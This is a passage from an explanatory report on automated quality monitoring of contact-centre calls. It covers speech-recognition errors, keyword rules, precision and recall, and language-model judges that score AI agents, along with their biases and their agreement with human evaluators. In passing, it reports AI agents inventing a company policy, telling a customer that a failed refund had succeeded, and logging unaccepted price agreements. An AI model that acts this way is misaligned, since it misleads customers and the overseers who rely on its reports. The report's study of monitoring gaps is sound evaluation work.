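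Park's system counted silences longer than five seconds and filler words such as "umm", which can mean that a representative is struggling. When each speaker is recorded on a separate channel, software can also measure how often they talk over each other. Many products add a sentiment score, an estimate of how positive or negative each remark is.

IBM researchers built an early system of this kind in the mid-2000s and described it in *Automated Quality Monitoring in the Call Center with ASR and Maximum Entropy* (Zweig, Siohan and colleagues, 2006). It used phrase matching to answer 21 of the 31 questions on an IBM help desk's scorecard, although the speech recogniser got about a third of the words wrong. A second model used silences, hesitations and 25 phrases to estimate whether a call was bad. The system ranked the calls so that evaluators could start with the worst.

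Park's 2008 version, also from IBM, had a separate classifier for each scorecard question. It sorted 77 test calls into good and bad with 72.7% accuracy. But 70% of the calls used to train it were good, so if the test calls had a similar mix, a program that passed every call would have been almost as accurate.

*Avaya Conversational Intelligence* (Mizgajski, Szymczak and colleagues, 2019) describes a product that transcribes calls as they happen. Current products, such as Calabrio's, also score chats and emails.

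### Checking one disclosure

Suppose staff at a debt collector's call centre must tell people, in any clear wording, that the call is an attempt to collect a debt. The centre writes a rule that flags a call unless the staff member says "attempt to collect a debt".

| What the representative says | Result of the rule | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| "This is an attempt to collect a debt." | Pass | Pass |
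| "I'm calling to collect the money you owe." | Flag | Pass |
| "This is an attempt to collect a debt. Well, not really, I'm just updating your details." | Pass | Flag |

The second call is a false alarm caused by a paraphrase. In the third, the representative says the required words and then contradicts them, so the rule misses a breach. Adding more phrases to the rule would reduce false alarms but would not catch the contradiction.

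Precision and recall describe these errors. Precision is the share of flagged calls that contain a breach, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of breaches that the rule flags. If 20 of 1,000 calls lack a valid disclosure and the rule flags 50 calls, including 15 of those 20, its precision is 30% (15/50) and its recall is 75% (15/20).

Brunello and colleagues measured how well 12 rules found the statements they were meant to detect. They ran the rules on transcripts of the same calls produced by two speech recognisers, one built in-house and one from Google. The table shows four of the rules.

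| Statement | Precision, in-house | Recall, in-house | Precision, Google | Recall, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | 96% | 94% | 100% | 3% |
| Question about age | 91% | 88% | 99% | 44% |
| Opening greeting | 99% | 55% | 99% | 49% |
| Request for permission to continue | 70% | 54% | 73% | 60% |

Google's recogniser got 18.7% of words wrong overall, against 28.8% for the in-house one. But the rules mostly did worse on Google's transcripts, because the experts had written them using only the in-house transcripts. Switching to a better recogniser can therefore make a centre's existing rules work less well.

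These figures measure how well the rule finds the statement, but a compliance check looks for calls where it is missing. If 1,000 representatives each gave the privacy notice once, the rule would wrongly flag about 60 of them as having omitted it using the in-house transcripts, and about 970 using Google's. The rule was still 91% accurate on Google's transcripts because most pieces of conversation contained no privacy notice and it correctly found none.

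Classifiers can handle varied wording better. In *Text-Based Detection of On-Hold Scripts in Contact Center Calls*, Galimzianov and Vyshegorodtsev (2024) trained one to recognise when representatives at a Russian telecom company put customers on hold or came back to them. They report average precision of 89% and recall of 91%. Those averages include irrelevant phrases, which made up 98% of the data. If the classifier classified nearly all of these correctly, its precision and recall on the hold phrases alone were about 84% and 87%.

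### Coverage and detection

Calabrio advertises scoring 100% of conversations "instead of the traditional 2%". The 100% refers to coverage, the share of calls the software processes. The share of breaches it detects is coverage multiplied by recall. Evaluators who review a random 2% of calls and recognise every breach in them find about 2% of all breaches. A rule with 75% recall that runs on every call flags 75% of the breaches it was written to detect, but no other kinds of breach.

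Zweig and colleagues tested the IBM system on 195 calls and defined the bad ones as the 20% that evaluators scored lowest. The 20% of calls that the software ranked worst included about 17 of the 39 bad calls (44%), compared with about 8 in a random selection of the same size. When evaluators listened to only a few of the worst-ranked calls, over 60% were bad, roughly three times the random rate.

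The software therefore made better use of evaluators' time, but more than half of the bad calls fell outside the worst-ranked fifth. Bad calls were also common by definition, whereas false alarms can easily outnumber real ones when breaches are rare.

### Why names, numbers and addresses go wrong

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested 12 freely available recognisers on role-played service calls in 14 English accents. The recognisers' average error rates ranged from about 8% to 16%. Averaged across recognisers, the rate was 7% for General American speakers and 15% for Singaporean ones, so a centre's rules may work less well for some customers and staff. The recordings were clearer than ordinary phone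 audio, which carries a narrower range of frequencies.

Transcription accuracy also depends on how the recording is split. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 got 11% of words wrong when people had marked where each piece of speech began and ended, and 43% wrong when the researchers cut the audio every 30 seconds instead.

A speech recogniser can have a low word error rate and still get important details wrong. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recognisers on 300 recordings of people dictating workplace messages with details such as dates, email addresses and account numbers. The recogniser with the lowest word error rate ranked only twelfth on these details. Even the best one, which got 91.8% of them right, made at least one mistake in 31% of the recordings.

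Ordinary words are easier to recognise than numbers and names because the rest of the sentence helps a recogniser guess them. "Thank you for" makes "calling" likely, but the surrounding words don't reveal the next digit of an order number or the spelling of an unusual surname. Long numbers and names also allow more errors. If a recogniser gets each digit right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get a ten-digit number entirely right only about 60% of the time.

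In Baumgartner and colleagues' test, speech recognisers got 94% of amounts, dates and other ordinary numerical expressions right, but the median recogniser got only 63% of email addresses and 55% of postal addresses right. Both kinds of address depend on symbols and on where one part ends and the next begins. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested AI agents that collect details from callers. The agents got phone numbers right in all three attempts 47% of the time, but got made-up names right in all three only 3% of the time.

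Singh and colleagues found similar errors in the logs of voice agents at Sprinklr. The agents misheard customers' names, order numbers, phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses. Some customers gave their phone number in the format the agent had requested, but the agent still got it wrong, asked again and often transferred them to a person. Spelling out a name did not always help. After a recognition error on a telecom call, the agent did what the customer wanted only 4% to 27% of the time, depending on how the researchers set it up and who was scoring.

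### When the reviewer reads the agent's own transcript

Many AI voice agents act on a transcript of the call, so a transcription error can mislead the agent as well as the reviewer. With a human representative, who hears the customer, it misleads only the reviewer. If the reviewer reads the same transcript as the AI agent, the agent's response to a misheard request looks correct.

Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, tested three voice agents that negotiate freight prices with truckers. Two used the same separate speech recogniser, and the third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that processes speech directly. A program played the trucker's side from recordings of one speaker, in telephone audio format but without a real phone line. The agents with the separate recogniser had word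 error rates of 5% and 6%, but got about 13% of the money amounts wrong. GPT-Live had a word error rate of 1.5% and got 3% of the amounts wrong.

In one recording, the trucker says "eighteen thousand", then corrects this to "eighteen thousand five hundred". The separate recogniser dropped the "five hundred" in 20 of 26 calls. The agent's reply showed which price it had understood in 12 cases, and in 11 of those the price was 18,000. Someone reading the transcript would have seen a trucker ask for 18,000 pesos and an agent respond to that price.

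The log can also differ from what the customer heard. In another call, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos, and the agent began to offer a little over 16,000. The trucker murmured "Ok" while it was still talking, as people do to show they are listening. The agent recorded an agreement at 16,500 and hung up. The log contained the agent's whole message, including the closing question of whether they had a deal, followed by "Ok", but the trucker had heard only the beginning. In 15 test calls per agent with interruptions like this, the two agents that relied on the separate recogniser recorded 25 agreements, 12 of them without the trucker's acceptance.

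Errors in the agent's own speech can be just as hard to detect. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) points out that when separate software turns the model's text into speech, it may misread a confirmation code or an amount that is correct in the text. The benchmark therefore uses a model that compares the audio itself with the intended text.

Reviewers need either the audio or a transcript from a different recogniser. In the freight test, GPT-Live's transcripts included the "five hundred" in all 13 of its calls, so comparing them with the other recogniser's would have exposed most of the errors. A company could compare two transcripts of every call automatically and have evaluators listen wherever a name, number or amount differs. This would not catch errors that both recognisers make.

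### What a search can find in an AI agent's conversations

Fixed disclosures and forbidden phrases are the easiest things to check. The company can require the agent to use exact wording, so the search doesn't have to allow for paraphrases. It can also search the text the agent generated, which has no speech recognition errors. On phone calls, though not in chats, the company still has to confirm that the customer heard the disclosure.

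Invented policies contain no telltale words to search for. Cursor's AI agent described its invented login policy in words that could have described a real one, so a search for "policy" would return correct answers along with false ones. Sentiment scores don't help either, because a customer can sound positive when the agent has failed. Dana said "Okay, thank you" although her refund had failed.

Pauses may even mislead a classifier trained on human calls. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that calling a tool made each of the three agents about a second slower to respond. GPT-Live sometimes filled the wait with phrases such as "let me check". If the classifier has learned to treat hesitation as a bad sign, it could mark down an agent for looking up the answer and favour one that makes it up immediately.

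Searches are more useful when a company checks the results against its own records. Galimzianov and Vyshegorodtsev suggest comparing hold phrases with the phone system's hold log to find calls where a representative asked a customer to wait without registering a hold. A company could similarly find every conversation in which an AI agent announced a refund and check each against the payment records. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, also uses ordinary code for exact checks of tool calls and judges for questions that need interpretation.

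A search can also find conversations on a rare topic that a random sample could easily miss. For example, searching for "bereavement", "funeral" and similar words would find most of the 40 calls about bereavement fares. If the agent had been giving everyone the wrong rule, the company could use the results to contact those customers.

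## Language models as judges: method and agreement with evaluators

A language model acting as a judge can read every conversation in which an AI agent mentioned a refund and assess whether the agent explained the refund rule correctly, or answer another scorecard question. A search can only find those conversations. Judges can also handle the volume of conversations an AI agent produces. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the US retailer Lowe's that scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. A human evaluator reviewing 50 a day would need about four years to review one day's records.

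### How a judge reaches a verdict

The company sends the judge a text prompt containing a scorecard question, rules for answering it, and the evidence, usually a transcript. The judge returns a verdict and a short reason in a fixed format so other software can record the score.

One of Nubank's judges checks whether the bank's AI agent collected a proper delivery address before ordering a replacement card. Gupta and colleagues publish two versions of its prompt. The first was about 12 lines long and left difficult cases to the model's common sense. With this prompt, the judge failed the agent for not asking for an address even when nobody needed a new card or the customer had already confirmed delivery to the address on file.

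The second version is about 80 lines long and takes the judge through four steps. The judge checks whether the customer needs a replacement card, then whether the bank will send a physical card, and then whether it will go to the address on file. If it won't, the judge checks whether the agent asked for every part of the new address, plus one further detail such as an apartment number or a landmark.

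Suppose a customer has lost a card and moved house. The agent asks for "your full address", the customer gives only a street and number, and the agent orders a replacement card. The answers to the first three steps are yes, yes and no. The judge fails the agent at the fourth step because, under the prompt's instructions, a vague request for a full address is not enough. It returns a 1 for the failure, with a sentence of explanation.

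That explanation helps an evaluator check the verdict but may not show how the model reached it. Nubank's format puts the score before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that follows the score can only justify that score, unless the model reasons before it starts to write. The ride-hailing company DiDi asks for the reason first.

According to AWS's *How DiDi built intelligent contact center QA with Amazon Bedrock*, DiDi uses language models as judges to score its human representatives' conversations in Spanish and Portuguese. Ordinary software calculates how long the customer waited and gives the judge the figure. If the judge reports spelling mistakes, the software looks for them in the representative's own messages, counts the real ones and determines whether the representative passes.

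### One question at a time, or the whole form

DiDi sends the judge its whole scorecard in a single call for each conversation, while Nubank uses a separate judge for each question. With a 20-question scorecard and 50,000 conversations a day, DiDi's method takes 50,000 calls and Nubank's takes a million, with the transcript sent again for each question. But separate judges let a company rewrite and retest one question without disturbing the others, and the answer to one question cannot influence the answer to another.

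Language model judges have agreed closely with human evaluators on narrow questions. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score each step of an agent's task separately, with notes on what to look for. Cohen's kappa between the model and a human rater was between 0.84 and 0.92, which somewhat overstates their agreement because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), people wrote 1,712 yes-or-no criteria for 452 spoken conversations, and the judge agreed with human evaluators 93% of the time. A contact centre can't write new criteria for every call, but it can split a broad question such as "Was the agent helpful?" into several narrow ones.

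Neither study tested the same questions together on a single form, so the high agreement may have had other causes. DiDi's whole-form method also seems to work. AWS, which sells the service DiDi uses, reports average accuracy of over 90% for compliance questions. But it gives no sample size and does not say how often representatives broke the rules, so a judge that passed everyone might have scored just as high.

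DiDi had a clearer result when it reduced what the judge could see. Representatives label each conversation with the customer's reason for getting in touch, and the judge checks the label. At first the judge saw the full list of possible labels and was right only 38% of the time. It kept rejecting reasonable labels because it had found slightly better ones, and rewording the prompt did not help. DiDi then asked it whether the representative's label was reasonable, and showed it the full list only if it rejected that label. DiDi also moved conversations labelled "Other" into a separate process. After these changes, accuracy rose to 86%.

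### Transcript or trace

A judge that reads only the transcript has the same blind spot as an evaluator who does, and would probably pass Dana's conversation.

A judge given the trace may still misread it. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, tested judging with and without the trace, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One judge saw only the question and the agent's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The other also saw the full trace, and decided whether it supported every factual claim in the answer.

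The researchers compared this second judge with an automatic check of the same 1,917 traces. The two agreed 77.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.09, because both rejected most answers. The automatic check accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. These figures imply that about six in ten of the answers the judge accepted had failed the check. *AgentLTL* suggests that the judge applied the same test as the check and added requirements of its own, but if so, every answer the judge accepted would have passed the check, and the two would have agreed 85.5% of the time. Either the two were measuring different things or one of them was often wrong.

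Software is safer than a language model judge for checking exact facts. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and AI agents working together, uses judges only for questions that software cannot answer from the system's records. In Dana's case, software can find the failed refund, and a judge can be used to check whether the agent told her the refund had succeeded.

Software checks can also be too literal. Purwar and Choudhary (2026) describe one in *MM-tau-p²*, Sprinklr's test of voice agents. It compares an agent's tool calls with an expected list, and fails an agent that asks the calculator for "2+1" when the list has "1+2". They propose giving a judge both lists and asking whether the agent made all the calls the conversation required.

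### Nubank's five questions

Gupta and colleagues built judges for five questions about Nubank's card delivery agent. Three analysts who knew the bank's procedures labelled 90 to 888 examples per question and explained their decisions. The majority answer became the reference.

The researchers then improved the prompts automatically. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, acted as the judge. Over about 500 rounds, GPT-5.1 reviewed the judge's mistakes alongside the analysts' explanations and proposed changes to the prompt. The researchers kept 30% of the examples for a final test. The table shows how often the judge gave the reference answer.

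| Question | Labelled examples | Always giving the commoner answer | First prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue failure | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Address collection | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Card delivery data check | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Completeness of resolution | 90 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

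Optimisation improved the judge on all four questions with results. The first prompt for address collection did worse than giving the same answer every time, so a company that used a sensible-looking prompt like this without testing it would have had a useless judge. Even after optimisation, the judge was wrong on more than a quarter of the delivery data examples.

The best result, 88.9%, is also the least certain. Thirty per cent of 90 examples is 27, so the figure appears to mean 24 right answers out of 27. Always giving the more common answer would have got 21 right. The 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 96%. Gupta and colleagues report much narrower intervals, including one of zero width for this question, but these reflect only how much the result varied across five runs of the same test. They show that the judge's accuracy is repeatable, but not that it would be as high on new conversations.

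### Judges that agree with each other

Gupta and colleagues also gave the card reissue question to seven models and measured how closely they agreed. With the first prompt, agreement was close to zero for most pairs. With the optimised prompt, kappa was 0.75 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, 0.90 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and 0.95 between GPT-5 and o3.

Gupta and colleagues say that agreement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini was exactly zero at first because the smaller model gave the same answer to every example. This starting point is a little doubtful, because a model that did so would be right about half the time on this question, but their accuracy table gives 78% for GPT-4.1-mini with the first prompt.

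After optimisation, the judge's 82% accuracy on the reissue question corresponds to a kappa of about 0.64 with the analysts' majority answer, because the two possible answers were about equally common. On the delivery data question, kappa is about 0.45 if the judge gave each answer as often as the analysts did. The models therefore agreed with each other much more than the tested judge agreed with the analysts.

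A detailed prompt can make models agree even when it is wrong, because every model that follows it makes the same mistakes. IRS reviewers who all used the same disputed flowchart had the same problem. On a question with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.95 means agreement on about 97% or 98% of examples. If GPT-5 were wrong on 18% of them, o3 would be wrong on nearly all of the same ones, so using o3 to check GPT-5 would catch few of the errors.

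Gupta and colleagues do not give accuracy figures for GPT-5 or o3, which may have been right more often than GPT-4.1-mini. They present the agreement between models as evidence that a well-specified prompt works across vendors, but all seven models came from OpenAI, and models from different companies might have agreed less. A company needs to test its judge on conversations for which it already knows the answer, because agreement with another judge doesn't show that either is right.

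### Judge scores and customer ratings

Nubank also tested its judges by releasing successive versions of the card delivery agent to customers and comparing the judges' scores with a satisfaction measure based on how likely customers were to recommend the service. Versions with lower failure rates generally had higher satisfaction. The two that improved most on the original cut the average failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points, and satisfaction rose by about 37 points. One version hardly improved on either measure.

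This evidence is useful because it comes from real customers who never saw the judges' scores. But it covers only about ten versions, and their abilities differed. The original could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, while later ones could look up deliveries and reissue cards. Those new abilities would please customers whether or not the judges were accurate.

The relationship was also much weaker across Nubank's other agents. The debt management agent gained 40 points in customer satisfaction while its failure rate fell by only 3.5 points. The credit limit agent cut failures by about 15 points on one question and 11 on another, but gained only 4.5 points in satisfaction. A team could reasonably use judge scores to decide which version of an agent to try next, but the scores would be much less useful for determining whether a particular customer had received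 a correct answer.

### Sprinklr's safety scores

Singh and colleagues compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 voice agent conversations, 120 in retail and 122 in telecom. Three trained annotators scored each conversation using the same definitions the models used. The conversations appear to be simulated, because the models' safety scores match those Purwar and Choudhary had published for tests in which software played the customer.

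The table shows five of the measures, averaged over three versions of the agent that had different information about the customer. The human scores come from the first annotator.

| Measure | Telecom: human | Telecom: GPT-4.1 | Telecom: GPT-5 | Retail: human | Retail: GPT-4.1 | Retail: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Asked for clarification when needed | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
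| Got names, numbers and other key details right | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Reached the goal after a speech recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Turn efficiency is the smallest number of turns that would have completed the task, divided by the number the agent took. Human evaluators and language model judges gave similar scores for turn efficiency and for whether the agent had asked for clarification. The models gave higher scores than the humans did for whether the agent had recovered from mishearing the customer.

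The largest gap was in the safety of irreversible actions on telecom calls, which the human annotator scored at 0.99 and the judges at 0.19. Singh and colleagues define this measure as the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations and plan changes, that the agent took only after the customer had explicitly confirmed them. On that definition, the annotator thought the agent had almost always asked first, and the judges thought it had usually acted without asking. Purwar and Choudhary likewise read the judges' low scores as a sign that the agents were unsafe. Singh and colleagues explain that people recorded far more safety events than the judges, and conclude that the judges overlooked actions the customer had not confirmed, although their own definition suggests the opposite.

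A company could not trust a pass if the judges overlooked unsafe actions, or a fail if they reported unsafe actions where people correctly saw none. The average scores don't show which reading is right, so someone would have to check whether the customer said "yes" just before each cancellation in the trace.

Locked SIM cards may explain part of the gap. An AI agent cannot unlock a SIM, so it should transfer the customer to a person. Purwar and Choudhary found that both judges sometimes called this transfer correct and sometimes counted it as a failure, even in very similar conversations. They rewrote the prompt to say that a locked SIM justified a transfer, but GPT-4.1 still gave contradictory verdicts in three such cases. GPT-5 accepted most transfers, including some that it should have failed. This is partly why it gave pass rates up to 17 points higher than GPT-4.1's.

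The human scores have problems too. For one version of the telecom agent, the three annotators' average counts of the turns it took to recover from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. One annotator's retail scores were identical for all three versions of the agent on every measure. Some averages are above 1 for measures that are proportions, which cannot exceed 1, such as 1.04 for how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have. But all three annotators gave the telecom agent high safety scores, so the gap does not depend on one person.

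Singh and colleagues measured agreement on averages, not on individual conversations, so an annotator and a judge could match while failing different ones. They also report a strong correlation between human and judge scores in retail across ten measures, at 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. One of those measures, a count of turns, has much larger values than the rest, which raises the correlation. When they compared only the order of the scores, the correlations fell to 0.62 and 0.54. These figures don't show whether a judge would have identified the conversations in which something went wrong.

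### How much depends on the question

A judge's reliability can vary widely from one criterion to another. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested model judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Three models voted on each criterion, and their majority answer agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74. Kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply lacked a referral to help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished. The vote did no better than the best single model, Google's Gemini, which reached 0.75. A contact centre would probably see a similar gap between judging whether the agent offered a transfer and judging whether it exaggerated what a product could do.

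Language models judge best when they are given the correct answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 questions, each with a correct answer and another model's attempt, and asked whether the attempt matched. The best judges agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.81, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.80. Half of the 54 models met the study's standard for judging as people do.

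Han and colleagues also explain why correlation is a poor measure of a judge. In their example, a judge marks every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranks the answers much as people do, so the correlation is 0.95, but kappa is only 0.45. On a scorecard with a pass mark, such a judge could fail many good conversations.

A company can give the judge the correct answer to a question about the returns window, but in most customer conversations the judge has to work out the answer from the company's documents, which is harder even for more recent models. *Unjamming Deferrals* used GPT-5.4, which is newer than any judge in the Nubank or Sprinklr studies, to score a university's policy assistant on 43 questions. GPT-5.4's kappa with the human consensus was 0.40 on whether the documents supported an answer, and only 0.14 on whether the answer was correct. It also gave higher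 scores for correctness, averaging 1.44 out of 2 compared with 1.24 from people.

The researchers then scored a second version of the assistant, which ran the same model without the memory-saving compression. Agreement on correctness rose to 0.46, while agreement on whether the documents supported the answer stayed at 0.39. People rated the second version clearly better, giving it an average of 1.43 for correctness, but the judge's scores improved much less. A company that relied on this judge to choose between the two could have picked the cheaper version without realising how much accuracy it was giving up.

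*Unjamming Deferrals* also used two other recent models as judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B. On the second version of the assistant, agreement among the three judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61 for support and 0.71 for correctness. As at Nubank, the judges seem to have agreed with each other more than GPT-5.4 agreed with people, although alpha and kappa are slightly different measures and the test had only 43 questions.

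A single figure can hide all this variation. Kumar and colleagues report that the judge in the Lowe's system scored 0.93 out of 1 for sorting conversations by topic and purpose. The system also rates every answer for helpfulness and truthfulness, but the study does not report how closely those ratings matched human ones. The 0.93 therefore does not measure whether the judge would notice a false answer.

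### Judges and people on the same test

A fair comparison of judge-human agreement with human-human agreement needs the same conversations, question and statistic for both. *MP-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in group conversations, uses different statistics. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 among three people and a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 between the judge and their majority answer. The studies in the table meet all three conditions, or come close.

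| Study | Question | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Does the answer match the correct one? | 0.80 | Up to 0.81 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Do the documents support the answer? | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Is the answer correct? | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| *Ask or Answer* | How good is the reply to a user who believes false health information? | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.55 |

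*Ask or Answer* (2026) uses Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa, and the other two studies use versions of kappa. In the last three rows, the judge's figure is its agreement with a consensus of three people. This should favour the judge, because a consensus is less affected by one person's quirks. The real gap may therefore be wider than the table shows.

On these results, language model judges match human evaluators when someone supplies the right answer, but otherwise fall short. There are exceptions, such as *Trace2Eval* (2026), which tested AI agents that write software. Its judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other on how rich the software's features were.

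None of these studies used a contact centre's scorecard. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often their three analysts agreed, and at Lowe's only one person labelled each record. The best figures on human agreement for contact centre questions still come from Danieli and colleagues, whose supervisors agreed fully on the opening procedure and hardly at all on active listening. A judge with a kappa of 0.40 would be a poor replacement for an evaluator on the opening procedure. The evaluators' answers on active listening vary too much to be a real test of the judge, even though it would appear to outperform them.

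Matching human evaluators may also be too low a standard, since a judge that learned to copy the IRS's reviewers would miss the same errors they did. A company can instead test its judge and its evaluators against its own records. It could take 200 conversations in which an AI agent announced a refund, look up which refunds customers received, and give the conversations and traces to both the evaluators and the judge. The company would then see how many failed refunds each caught, and whether the judge caught any that the evaluators missed.

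## Systematic errors in automated judging

A judge's mistakes matter more when they tend to be in the same direction. Suppose a judge's scores out of 100 are typically off by 10 points, as often too high as too low. Over 10,000 conversations, the average would be off by about 0.1 points, and over a million, by about 0.01. But if the judge also gives every polite conversation 3 points too many, and the AI agent is always polite, the average stays 3 points too high however many conversations the company scores.

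Errors in yes-or-no verdicts cancel out only if the judge wrongly passes about as many conversations as it wrongly fails, which is unlikely when breaches are rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations contain a breach, a judge that correctly classifies 99% of each group will miss 10 breaches and wrongly flag 9,990 sound conversations. Scoring a conversation several times can expose random errors, because the verdicts will differ, but it won't expose an error the judge makes every time.

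### Thirteen details that should not matter

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested whether irrelevant details change a judge's verdict. They took 3,000 real contact centre transcripts and made versions that differed in one of 13 attributes, such as the representative's gender or politeness. They then had 18 models answer scorecard questions about each version. A model checked that the altered transcripts kept their meaning, and a human audit confirmed this for at least 98% of them.

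The main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the judge gives different answers for the two versions. It ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The table shows the average flip rate across models for some of the attributes.

| What differed between versions | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Notes from past coaching | 16.4% |
| Name and phrases suggesting ethnicity | 9.7% |
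| Customer's status, such as VIP | 9.6% |
| Past QA scores | 9.0% |
| Displayed empathy | 7.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Name alone suggesting ethnicity | 6.0% |

Some flips would occur even if the transcripts were unaltered, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers measured this by running the judges repeatedly on the original transcripts. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer 1.3% of the time, well below its flip rate of 5.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer on a repeat run but flipped on 10.6% of altered pairs. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 9.0% and 10.9%, so most of its flips could be random.

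Repeat runs don't show how a harmless edit, such as a different greeting, would affect a judge's verdicts. Changing only a name flipped 6% of verdicts, and changing politeness flipped hardly more, so part of the effect may be a general sensitivity to any change in the text. The flip rate also counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether politeness raises or lowers scores. Some flips may be reasonable, since one scorecard question is about the customer's experience and the judge is instructed to consider tone when answering it.

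A company can't rely on accuracy to choose a stable judge. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini answered 81% and 79% of questions correctly, but their flip rates were 6.3% and 10.9%. Telling the judge to be fair helped only modestly. Across eight models, the effect ranged from a 0.3-point rise in flip rate to a 4.2-point fall.

### Which details apply to an AI agent

An AI agent has no ethnicity, religion or disability. The company may give it a name and voice that suggest a gender, but these are the same in every conversation. Politeness, formality, displayed empathy and the customer's status are still relevant when the agent is an AI.

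Bias in an automated judge is harder to average out when the AI agent's style is uniform. If a judge is more willing to call an issue resolved when the agent apologises warmly, the scores of 200 human representatives will rise by different amounts, because some are warm and others curt, while an AI agent that always apologises warmly will benefit every time. This could also distort a comparison between the AI agent and human staff, even if the same judge scores both on the same questions.

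AI agents can also have an equivalent of past scores and coaching notes. For example, a company might tell the judge that last week's version of the agent often mishandled refunds, so that it knows what to look for. Based on Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' evidence, this could change verdicts on conversations that the agent handled correctly. It is safer to leave the agent's record out of the prompt and ask the judge a specific question about refunds.

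### Preference for familiar output

Models may also judge their own output too favourably. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the test closest to a scorecard, in which 12 models answered yes-or-no questions about their own and each other's work. Software could check many of the answers, such as whether a text contained commas.

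Researchers measured how often each judge wrongly passed requirements that an answer had failed. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of those by unrelated models, its ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at 1.47, with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.5.

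The effect was much clearer on programming tasks, where GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and that small denominator makes the ratio large. A model that misunderstood a programming task when writing the code may misunderstand it again when checking the code, which would produce the same result without any favouritism.

On medical conversations, the self-preference ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.54, so some judges were harder on their own output than on that of others. Self-preference was stronger on questions about communication than on questions about accuracy. A scorecard that mostly asks about tone and listening may therefore be more affected by this bias than one that asks whether the agent stated the refund rule correctly.

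In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical test, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Even Qwen did this, though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias.

Judges' preference for their own answers can extend to those of related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older families choose between pairs of answers that the judging model had not written. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave those answers. Text from their own family was also easier for judges to predict, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the effect, although the researchers don't treat this as proof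 of a cause.

However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety test, found no strong sign that leading models favoured models from their own families. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that early studies did not separate this from bias. Pombal and colleagues avoid this confusion on their writing and programming tasks by counting only passes that software showed to be wrong.

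### Fluent answers and missing evidence

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists known biases among judges towards answers that are longer, better formatted or free of expressed doubt. An AI agent that confidently states an invented refund rule could benefit from all three. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research showing that judges tend to overrate wrong answers when they have no correct answer for comparison.

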